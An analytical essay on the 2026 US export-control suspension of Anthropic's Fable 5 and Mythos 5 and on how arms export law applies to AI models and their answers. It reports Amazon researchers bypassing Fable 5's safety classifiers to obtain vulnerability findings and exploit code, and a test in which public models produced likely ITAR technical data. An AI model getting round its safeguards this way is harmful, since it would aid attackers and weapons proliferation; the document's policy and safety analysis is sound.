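Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was at first available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

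Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the administration had considered export controls on Anthropic a few weeks earlier because a South Korean telecommunications company had access to Mythos. Officials held off when Anthropic revoked the access. On June 2, President Trump then signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for developers to show advanced models to officials before release. Axios reports in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

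Soon after the release, Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy was also worried about the hacking abilities of every other leading model.

A White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours on Friday to withdraw Fable 5 and turned to export controls only as "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) remembers a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true if the call came after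 hours of discussion.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an individual license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

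The requirement covered foreign users such as a logistics firm in Brazil or a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and checking their location would not have been enough because the letter included foreigners in the United States. The company therefore suspended both models for everyone, including American citizens, whom the requirement did not cover. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed online.

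### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two powers. The first was the power under section 744.22(b) to send is-informed letters about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

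The second was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. It lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Critics found the first ground odd because section 744.22 is about the military intelligence services of particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person, including people with no connection to those services. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of end use, "without precedent".

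The best reply is that an online service can't easily tell the accountant from the spy. A GRU officer could open an account in Lisbon under a false name, so a license requirement limited to customers who said they were in Russia would have stopped almost nobody. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for a sale in a third country if the item might be diverted.

This is a reasonable defense of a worldwide control on Fable 5. It works less well for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had chosen that model's users individually, although officials did not always trust its choices, as the South Korean case shows. It hardly works for Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company already knew who they were.

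The second ground does not depend on particular countries, so it avoids the problem of geography, but it raises difficulties of procedure and definition. Four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Mayer Brown points out that information counts as "technology" only in relation to another item, and that Lutnick did not identify one. The letter covered the models themselves, while the AI Diffusion Rule had covered weights.

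Both grounds also depended on treating remote access as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier advice to cloud companies. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exclusion for published software might also have helped Anthropic, on the theory that the company had widely disseminated its models. This seems wrong, because subscribers could use Fable 5 but never received a copy they were free to pass on, and the weights were secret.

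The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written before the letter became public, he calls the legal framework "facially plausible". Weights are the easiest part of a model to control as technology, but a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people needed to fix the flaw. The government might also treat dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, as controlled technology. To justify blocking all foreign use on that basis, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop those answers.

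### The case for acting first

Some export lawyers thought the order was right. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless argues that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the exports at once and settle the technical merits later.

This is a strong argument because the government can lift an unnecessary suspension within weeks but can't undo a break-in at a power company. The administration also had few alternatives, since its own review system was voluntary and Anthropic had declined to withdraw the model. Just Security similarly argues that one-off private orders may be the government's only option unless it is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI.

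But the suspension also hindered cyberdefense, because companies use the same models to find and repair flaws in their systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The argument for caution also supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it gave officials no new reason to cut off Mythos 5, which Anthropic had intentionally released with fewer safeguards to selected defenders.

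Officials also disagreed about when the suspension should end. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, wanted it lifted once Anthropic had fixed the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks and was outside Anthropic's control.

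### Whether the safeguards had seriously failed

According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail badly enough to make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and Amodei refused. Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

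Anthropic agreed that the bypass worked but thought it was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, reported that the demonstration had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities.

Anthropic later repeated the work with weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

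If these results are right, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. The results are fairly good evidence, because Anthropic named the models and the government or Amazon could repeat the tests. But they cover only what Amazon obtained. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, so the important question was whether the same bypass would work for harder and more dangerous tasks. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but gives no test results for such tasks.

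The government published no evidence. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying Politico's reporting, quotes a senior White House official's claim that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. This is weak sourcing for an important point, and the claim may mean only that the agency confirmed the bypass worked, which Anthropic did not dispute.

The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about severity, and the industry had no agreed measure of it. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The measure would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The government might have scored it higher on the second,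 but outsiders can't tell without seeing the government's evidence.

### Testing before the order

Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours, by Anthropic's count, trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior, but Anthropic warned at the launch that someone probably would eventually. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company also says the government explicitly approved the release.

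The administration had taken part in a good deal of testing before it acted. It is much less clear how much testing anyone did between Jassy's call on Thursday and the letter on Friday evening. At a House hearing in July, covered by S&P Global (2026), BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. He did not describe any particular test.

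Officials had not agreed on how capable a model had to be to cause concern, either. The June 2 executive order had given them 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and deciding which models needed special treatment. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) concludes that this process was almost certainly unfinished ten days later, when Lutnick restricted the two models.

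### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on Monday, June 15. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that CAISI took part and that Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. The department was willing to restore Fable 5 if Anthropic dealt with the bypass, but the two sides still disagreed about whether the bypass was a real problem. Talks continued almost daily.

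On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes. Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters counted more than 100 companies and institutions in the annex, according to The State of AI. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

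The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government's main concern was who would use the models, since it could check a hundred organizations but not millions of subscribers. It also means the government could have restored access for vetted users much earlier, because checking who they were did not depend on any repair to Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. In an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations while the company and the government discussed adding more.

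In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique Amazon reported more than 99 percent of the time. That figure does not show how well the model would resist other techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. A user may still get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. If Anthropic was right about the severity of the bypass, the repair probably made little difference to attackers. It was still useful for ending the dispute, because the government could see that the company had fixed the specific fault.

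CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", apparently meaning both versions, but gives no scores. If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, the government's suspension of the model is hard to explain, unless it believed that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

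According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, and report malicious activity. The department can restore the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

Anthropic lists further commitments of its own. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them. It will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of the safeguards and let them test the fixes. It has also promised computing power for government research and support for a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic points out that some of this work continues nearly two years of earlier testing with the government, so not all of it resulted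 from the June order.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted and who would decide.

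These were the right questions, particularly the one about other models, because the value of restricting Fable 5 depended on the answer. The members asked for a response by June 26.

At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that the June 12 letter had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. This answer is convincing for section 744.22 but leaves the question open for section 4817, where the four members had cited a separate process in the statute itself.

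The government issued the order without review by the Defense and Energy departments, which could have advised on whether the models would help foreign military intelligence, the stated reason for the order. An emergency might justify skipping that review for a day or two, but the restriction lasted more than two weeks.

Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but told the committee that more regulation would not necessarily improve national security.

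### Allies and the charge of retaliation

Foreign governments learned that their hospitals, banks and ministries could lose an American model overnight. The AI Diffusion Rule had favored companies from 18 allied places, but the June letter applied equally to companies in Ottawa and Moscow. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning AI that their own countries control.

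*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues that such measures encourage allies to build their own models or rely more on open ones. It mentions a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The shutdown's lasting effect is hard to judge, because such plans have several causes and competitive models are expensive to build. The worry also existed in American policy circles. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that cutting off all foreign users undermined the government's own program to promote exports of American AI.

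Some observers suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier that year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

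There is also evidence against this explanation. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to want its models shut down, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had cooperated. Hostility may have made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic's assurances without being the reason they acted. In August, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as a violation of the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling concerned the supply-chain label and did not decide whether the export order was lawful.

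### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not publicly challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion, an American company that makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it.

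Legion argues that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films. Congress has barred the president from restricting these under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the EAR have no such limit, so this argument may not help much against an order based on export law. The claim that a subscription is not an export looks stronger.

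No ruling or dismissal has been publicly reported as of early December 2026. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so it could argue that the judge has nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that a defendant can't always end a case by stopping the conduct, especially when it remains free to start again. Lutnick expressly kept that option. Until a court rules, BIS can claim the same power over another model with no precedent against it.

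### Later models

No second order of this kind has become public. Is-informed letters are secret, so one could exist, but another worldwide shutdown would be hard to hide.

The government has obtained restricted releases without a license requirement. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 received partial relief, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown officials the model beforehand and limited the first release at their request, describing this as a short-term step.

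OpenAI agreed to this two weeks after the government shut down its main competitor's best models, so it is hard to know how voluntary the arrangement was. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order.

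## Models built for defense under arms export law

The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both general-purpose models, under the EAR. A model that a company builds for a weapon can instead fall under the stricter ITAR. The company must then register with the State Department, even if it makes only one such product and never exports it, according to eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*.

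### Articles, data, software and services

Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?* defines a defense article as any item or technical data that the U.S. Munitions List (USML) designates. Under eCFR's *Technical data*, technical data includes information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article, as well as software "directly related" to one. It excludes principles that schools and universities commonly teach, information in the public domain, and general descriptions of what a system does.

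The ITAR define software to include algorithms and application programs. They do not mention model weights, but software is the natural category because a computer loads weights to perform a task. The classification matters less here than under the EAR, because weights tied closely enough to a weapon count as technical data whether they are software or information.

A defense service is help that an American gives a foreign person with designing, making, repairing, operating or using a defense article. Training foreign forces also counts. An American engineer who helps a foreign army connect an open-weight model to its artillery therefore provides a defense service, even if the model and every document the engineer relies on are public.

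The control on services also removes much of the uncertainty about remote use. A company that runs a targeting model on its own servers for a foreign air force needs approval even if it never sends the weights abroad, because it is helping the air force use its weapons.

### The "specially designed" test

Many USML entries cover an item only if it is "specially designed" for a stated purpose. Under eCFR's *Specially designed*, software meets the basic definition if it is for use in or with a defense article, or if its development gave it the properties responsible for the performance or function that the entry describes. The same definition applies to parts, so on its own it would include every screw in a tank. The regulation therefore releases a part or piece of software if any of the following is true:

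1. The State Department has ruled that the item is subject to the EAR.
2. The item is a screw, washer, wire or similar piece of hardware.
3. The item has the same function and performance as one used in a product that has reached production and is not on the USML, and its form and fit are the same or equivalent.
4. The developer knew that the item would be used with both USML products and other products.
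5. The developer made the item for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

The release for general-purpose software covers most commercial models. The release for mixed use could cover a vision model that a company develops for both armed drones and crop surveys. To use either release, a company needs documents written during the model's development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts.

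Whether a model is "specially designed" can depend on its developer's intent rather than its capability. For example, two companies might train identical networks to track vehicles from the air. One planned from the start to sell to both weapons makers and city traffic departments, and has a marketing plan that proves it. The other intended its network solely for an armed drone. Only the second network is specially designed.

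This is consistent with the rule that intended use is not, by itself, a factor in deciding jurisdiction. A customer's plans do not turn a finished commercial model into a weapon part, but what the developer knew while making the model can determine whether it was specially designed. Fine-tuning is presumably new development, so the paperwork for a general-purpose model would not cover a version the company later adapts for one missile.

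### The entries most likely to cover a model

Categories I to XII of eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, which include missiles, ships, aircraft, military electronics and sensors, do not mention AI. But several entries describe tasks that developers now use AI to do.

| Category | What the entry covers | Must it be "specially designed"? |
|---|---|---|
| IV, missiles and bombs | Guidance and seeker systems | Yes |
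| VI, naval vessels | Control systems that let unmanned vessels navigate by themselves | No |
| VIII, aircraft | Flight controls that react to threats without a pilot's input, and control systems for drone swarms | No |
| IX, military training | Software that can simulate battle management or the effects of listed weapons | No |
| XI, military electronics | Radar that recognizes targets automatically at a resolution finer than 0.3 meters | No |
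| XI, military electronics | Software for intelligence purposes that analyzes signals | Yes |
| XII, sensors and fire control | Imaging systems that automatically identify military or intelligence targets | No |
| XIII, miscellaneous | Military or intelligence software for breaking codes | No |

Most of these entries describe whole systems. A model inside such a system is usually covered because each category also includes technical data directly related to its articles, and technical data includes software.

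The releases help only where an entry uses the words "specially designed". The naval entry does not use them, and it covers control systems that let unmanned vessels perceive their surroundings, avoid hazards and follow the rules of navigation without human help. A crewless cargo ship needs such a system. The entry is not limited to vessels of war, although the ship's maker could point out that the category's title refers to them. A plan to sell only to shipping companies would not settle whether the entry applies.

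The entry on simulation is even broader, because it covers software that "can be used" to simulate battle management. A literal reading might include any language model that can play through a battle when asked. The State Department probably doesn't read it this way, but there is a real risk that the entry would cover a version sold to foreign armies for war games.

Coverage is easier to determine when classified material is involved. Several categories cover any part or system that contains certain classified software or whose development uses classified information. Several also cover developmental systems funded by the Defense Department, unless the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military use. A developer that takes Defense Department funding for something it also hopes to sell to hospitals should make sure the contract identifies both uses.

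### From a general model to a munition

If the US company sells its general-purpose model to the Brazilian army, which uses it unchanged to translate documents and draft reports, the model clearly stays under the EAR. It would stay there even if an American contractor installed it in an armored vehicle, although the vehicle would be a defense article. The contractor could list the model on the State Department license for the vehicle instead of dealing with two agencies. But if the company's own engineers went to Brazil to connect the model to the vehicle's gun, they would be providing a defense service.

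If a company fine-tunes a model on unclassified military doctrine, such as manuals on how a brigade plans a river crossing, the model probably remains under the EAR, because doctrine explains how forces fight and is not required to build or operate a particular weapon. But an unclassified manual for operating a missile launcher may be technical data if the government has not approved its public release, so the company has to check what is in the collection. Selling the model to teach foreign officers is riskier, because the ITAR's definition of military training includes training aids and military advice. The company might then be providing a defense service even though the model is not a defense article.

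The hardest case is a model fine-tuned on controlled technical data, such as repair files for a military radar. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that simulation results based on controlled mission scenarios can also be controlled.

The status of the weights is uncertain because the ITAR have no specific rule on whether a model inherits the status of its training data. One argument for control is that a defense article, such as a military gyroscope, remains controlled after someone builds it into another product, such as an airliner. But training differs from installing a part because it uses the repair files to make small changes to billions of numbers, and much of the text may be impossible to recover.

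Friling Law suggests that weights may be controlled if they "reflect controlled system characteristics or operational capabilities". This is sensible advice for a cautious company but too vague to be a good legal test, since almost any useful training leaves some trace. The USML's category on explosives is more precise. It stops applying to a controlled substance once someone turns it into an uncontrolled product, provided nobody can easily recover the substance by methods such as dissolving, melting or sieving. A similar rule for models would depend on whether a user could recover the technical data by asking questions. A model that recites the radar's repair procedure would clearly remain controlled. Until the State Department adopts such a rule, the company should treat the weights as controlled.

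A network that recognizes targets for one guided bomb is clearly controlled under the ITAR. It belongs to a seeker system specially designed for a bomb, and it was developed for that product alone, so neither the general-purpose nor the mixed-use release applies. The weights need approval for export, even if the network misses half its targets. The labeled images also need approval if they are required to make the seeker work. If the developer started from an open vision model, the original remains outside the controls and only the adapted version comes under the ITAR.

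Friling Law would go further and treat a targeting algorithm as potentially controlled if it "materially contributes to weapons deployment capability". The firm cites no State Department ruling for this standard. The standard seems broader than the ITAR's tests of "required" information and "directly related" software, since taken literally it could include a weather model that helps pilots choose when to attack.

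### Defense versions of commercial models

In November 2024, the American data-labeling company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had adapted using military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Scale offered the model only in controlled US government environments. Based on that description, Defense Llama resembles the model trained on unclassified doctrine, and its training alone probably does not bring it under the ITAR. That could change if the training material included unreleased weapons manuals, or if Scale adapted the model to plan attacks with a particular missile.

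In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. The company said it had improved their handling of classified material and their understanding of intelligence and defense documents. Helping analysts read reports is an intelligence purpose, but the entry for intelligence software in Category XI also requires the software to collect, exploit or analyze information from the electromagnetic spectrum, or to counter such work. A model that summarizes embassy cables would probably not meet that requirement, though one that its developer trained specifically to interpret intercepted radio traffic might meet it.

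Supplying either product to American officials in the United States is not an export. Export law becomes relevant when an allied government wants a copy or a foreign engineer joins the project.

### Asking the State Department to decide

A company that is unsure whether arms export law covers its model may file a commodity jurisdiction request on Form DS-4076, without registering first. The State Department consults the Defense and Commerce departments, and sometimes other agencies and industry. According to the eCFR, the State Department must give a preliminary response within ten working days of a complete request. If it hasn't made a final decision after 45 days, the company can ask for faster processing. A company that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a deputy assistant secretary, who has 30 days to answer, and then to an assistant secretary.

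A ruling that a model belongs under the EAR is valuable because it is one of the grounds for release from the "specially designed" test. But the ruling covers a particular article, and a developer may update its model every few weeks. A company that adds radar repair files to the training data after a favorable ruling can't safely rely on that ruling.

The department can also designate an item that is not on the list if the item offers "equivalent performance capabilities" to a defense article. A civilian vision network that recognized tanks as well as a missile's seeker does could be designated, even if its paperwork were in order.

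The State Department's broadest power covers items that provide "a critical military or intelligence advantage". The department places such an item in Category XXI of the US Munitions List until it amends the appropriate part of the list, according to the ITAR text reproduced by Lexaris, a legal monitoring service. Officials consider the item's function and performance, and whether other countries control it.

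Category XXI would therefore let the State Department control a frontier model based on its capabilities, even if the developer did not design it for a weapon. This would be a drastic step for a commercial product, because the developer would need approval before its foreign engineers could work on the weights and could no longer release the model from these controls by publishing it. The regulations do not specify how large an advantage the model must provide. The lack of similar controls abroad would count against the designation.

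### The international test

Most other arms exporters work from the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate export controls. Its munitions list has separate entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22). As SIPRI explains, software can be controlled either because an entry describes it or because it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The word "modified" matters for AI because manufacturers often adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

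Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to achieve or exceed its controlled performance, characteristics or functions. A textbook on image recognition helps an engineer build a missile seeker, but it is not required in this sense because it is not what makes the seeker meet its specification. A set of infrared images labeled to train that seeker to distinguish tanks from trucks might well be required.

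Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI suggests looking for evidence of a model's purpose at each stage of development, when developers set its goals, prepare the data, choose the learning method and train it. Basic algorithms are usually too general to count. Raw data does little by itself, but people gradually shape it for a purpose as they select, label and enlarge it. The finished model may show the same purpose, especially if its developers chose categories relevant only to a weapon. Brockmann notes that many arms manufacturers prepare their own data or commission it, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

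This approach works well for a missile seeker, whose training data consists largely of examples of what it has to recognize, but less well for a language model, which learns most of its abilities from a huge mixture of ordinary text. The fine-tuning data may reveal a military purpose while contributing little of the model's skill. Brockmann acknowledges that manufacturers may still put off-the-shelf models into sensitive military systems, and that countries differ in how strictly they apply "specially designed or modified". French and Polish authorities could therefore classify the same model differently.

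Brockmann recommends official guidance on both tests and perhaps new list entries for sensitive applications such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that exporters could check. The United States had already tried such an entry for satellite images.

### The 2020 control on geospatial software

The control took effect on January 6, 2020, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used for images, to analyze geospatial images and point clouds, which are digital models of a surface. The software also had to do all of the following:

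1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, and collecting examples of what the network should and should not look for.
2. Adjust the positive examples to reduce differences in scale, color and rotation.
3. Train the network on both kinds of example.
4. Use the trained network to find objects by matching their rotational patterns.

An exporter needed a license for every country except Canada, and BIS reviewed applications case by case. The only license exception was for certain transfers by or to US government agencies. BIS imposed the control immediately and invited comments afterwards.

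The software went into ECCN 0D521, part of a temporary class called 0Y521, where the Y stands for any of the letters A to E. BIS created the class in 2012 for items that no existing entry covers. With the agreement of the Defense and State departments, the Commerce Department can add an item if the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy justifies control. The classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed an equivalent control to an international body. BIS can extend it beyond three years only if the head of BIS determines that doing so is in the national interest and publishes the decision.

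The government submitted its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement during the first year, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and their limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore used both extensions. Its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) made the second, which moved the expiry date to January 6, 2023.

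The control then appears to have lapsed. In June 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave the 2023 date and listed no later amendment to the table. The table still includes the software, but it also includes an epoxy whose temporary classification ran out in 2016, so being listed does not show that a control is in force. Unless BIS moved the software to another entry, it became EAR99.

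The pandemic explains the delay at Wassenaar, but the entry also had weaknesses. It applied only to software that met all four conditions, so a developer could avoid it by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands or by using a network that did not match rotational patterns. It covered the training software but not the trained network, so a foreign army that needed a license to buy the software could have bought a finished network for spotting aircraft without one, unless another rule applied. BIS published no test of how much the software would help a military.

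Still, describing a function has one clear advantage over counting training operations. ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, needs about 8 × 10^9 operations to process one picture, and about three times as many when it is learning from the picture. The standard training run passes 90 times through 1.28 million pictures:

3 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 2.8 × 10^18 operations

A network trained with less than a thirty-millionth of the 10^26-operation threshold in ECCN 4E091 can find vehicles in satellite images. No compute threshold meant for frontier models would cover it.

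## Model answers that contain controlled technical information

Export law can apply to a model's answers even when nobody built the model for defense. The US company's general-purpose model is EAR99, and under BIS's advice to cloud companies, letting a Brazilian engineer use it online does not export software. But the company still sends the model's answers to Brazil. If an answer includes instructions for building a missile's guidance system that are detailed enough to be useful, the company may have exported technical data without the State Department's approval.

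### Why the author doesn't matter

The ITAR's definition of technical data and the EAR's definition of technology both depend on what the information is for, not on who or what wrote it. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a detailed schematic of a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether it appears in a leaked document or a chat window. A rule that depended on authorship would also be easy to evade, since a company could have a model redraw a controlled blueprint and export the copy.

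The ITAR and the EAR both use the word "models", but not to mean AI models. In CustomsMobile's copy of the ITAR, the word appears next to "mockups" in a list of objects that reveal technical data. Mayer Brown notes that the word has been in the EAR's definition of technology since at least 1996.

The amount of detail in an answer matters more. Mayer Brown notes that the Export Control Reform Act covers information "necessary" for an item, while the EAR use the word "required". "Required" is narrower and has much the same meaning as on the Wassenaar lists. An explanation of how infrared cameras work is therefore not controlled technology, but instructions for making a detector with the sensitivity described in a control list entry might be.

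A general-purpose model could write such instructions in two ways. It might repeat a controlled document from its training data, and Steptoe (2024) cites research in which people got models to do this. It might also combine general descriptions, each too vague to count as technology, into instructions detailed enough to count. Canadian exporters face the same two risks, according to Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects*. Removing controlled documents from the training data reduces the first risk but not necessarily the second.

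If a model runs entirely outside the United States and was not trained on controlled US data, Steptoe thinks its answers may not be subject to the EAR. If it was trained on such data, whether the EAR applies might depend on how much of an answer's value came from US content. That share would be very hard to calculate because nobody can reliably trace an answer to particular documents.

### The Law Reform Institute's test

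The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group whose leaders include former State Department lawyers, tested whether AI models already produce controlled information. By the end of 2025, it had questioned publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of the US Munitions List. An ITAR expert who used to analyze commodity jurisdiction requests for the State Department helped assess the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

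The institute asked only straightforward questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. A determined adversary would probably get more information. Just Security cites research in which professional testers bypassed such safeguards more than 70 percent of the time.

The institute describes the test as a proof of concept. It did not measure how often the models produced controlled information or build anything to check that the answers were accurate. It also kept the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a guide to evading the ITAR. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can't repeat the test. They also can't judge how serious the answers were, because the munitions list includes both nuclear weapons and much less alarming equipment.

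The missing accuracy check also affects the legal finding, because if a model gives the wrong dimensions for a part, it is doubtful that anyone "requires" them to make it. An experienced analyst can tell whether an answer has the kind of detail controlled under the ITAR, but may not be able to tell whether the part would work. The test is good evidence that models write text that looks like technical data, but weaker evidence that they help anyone build a weapon.

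The test is still a capability assessment, unusual because it concerns conventional weapons. It compares the model's answers with a legal definition. To measure practical benefit, a test might give two groups of engineers the same design problem, let only one use the model, and compare their designs.

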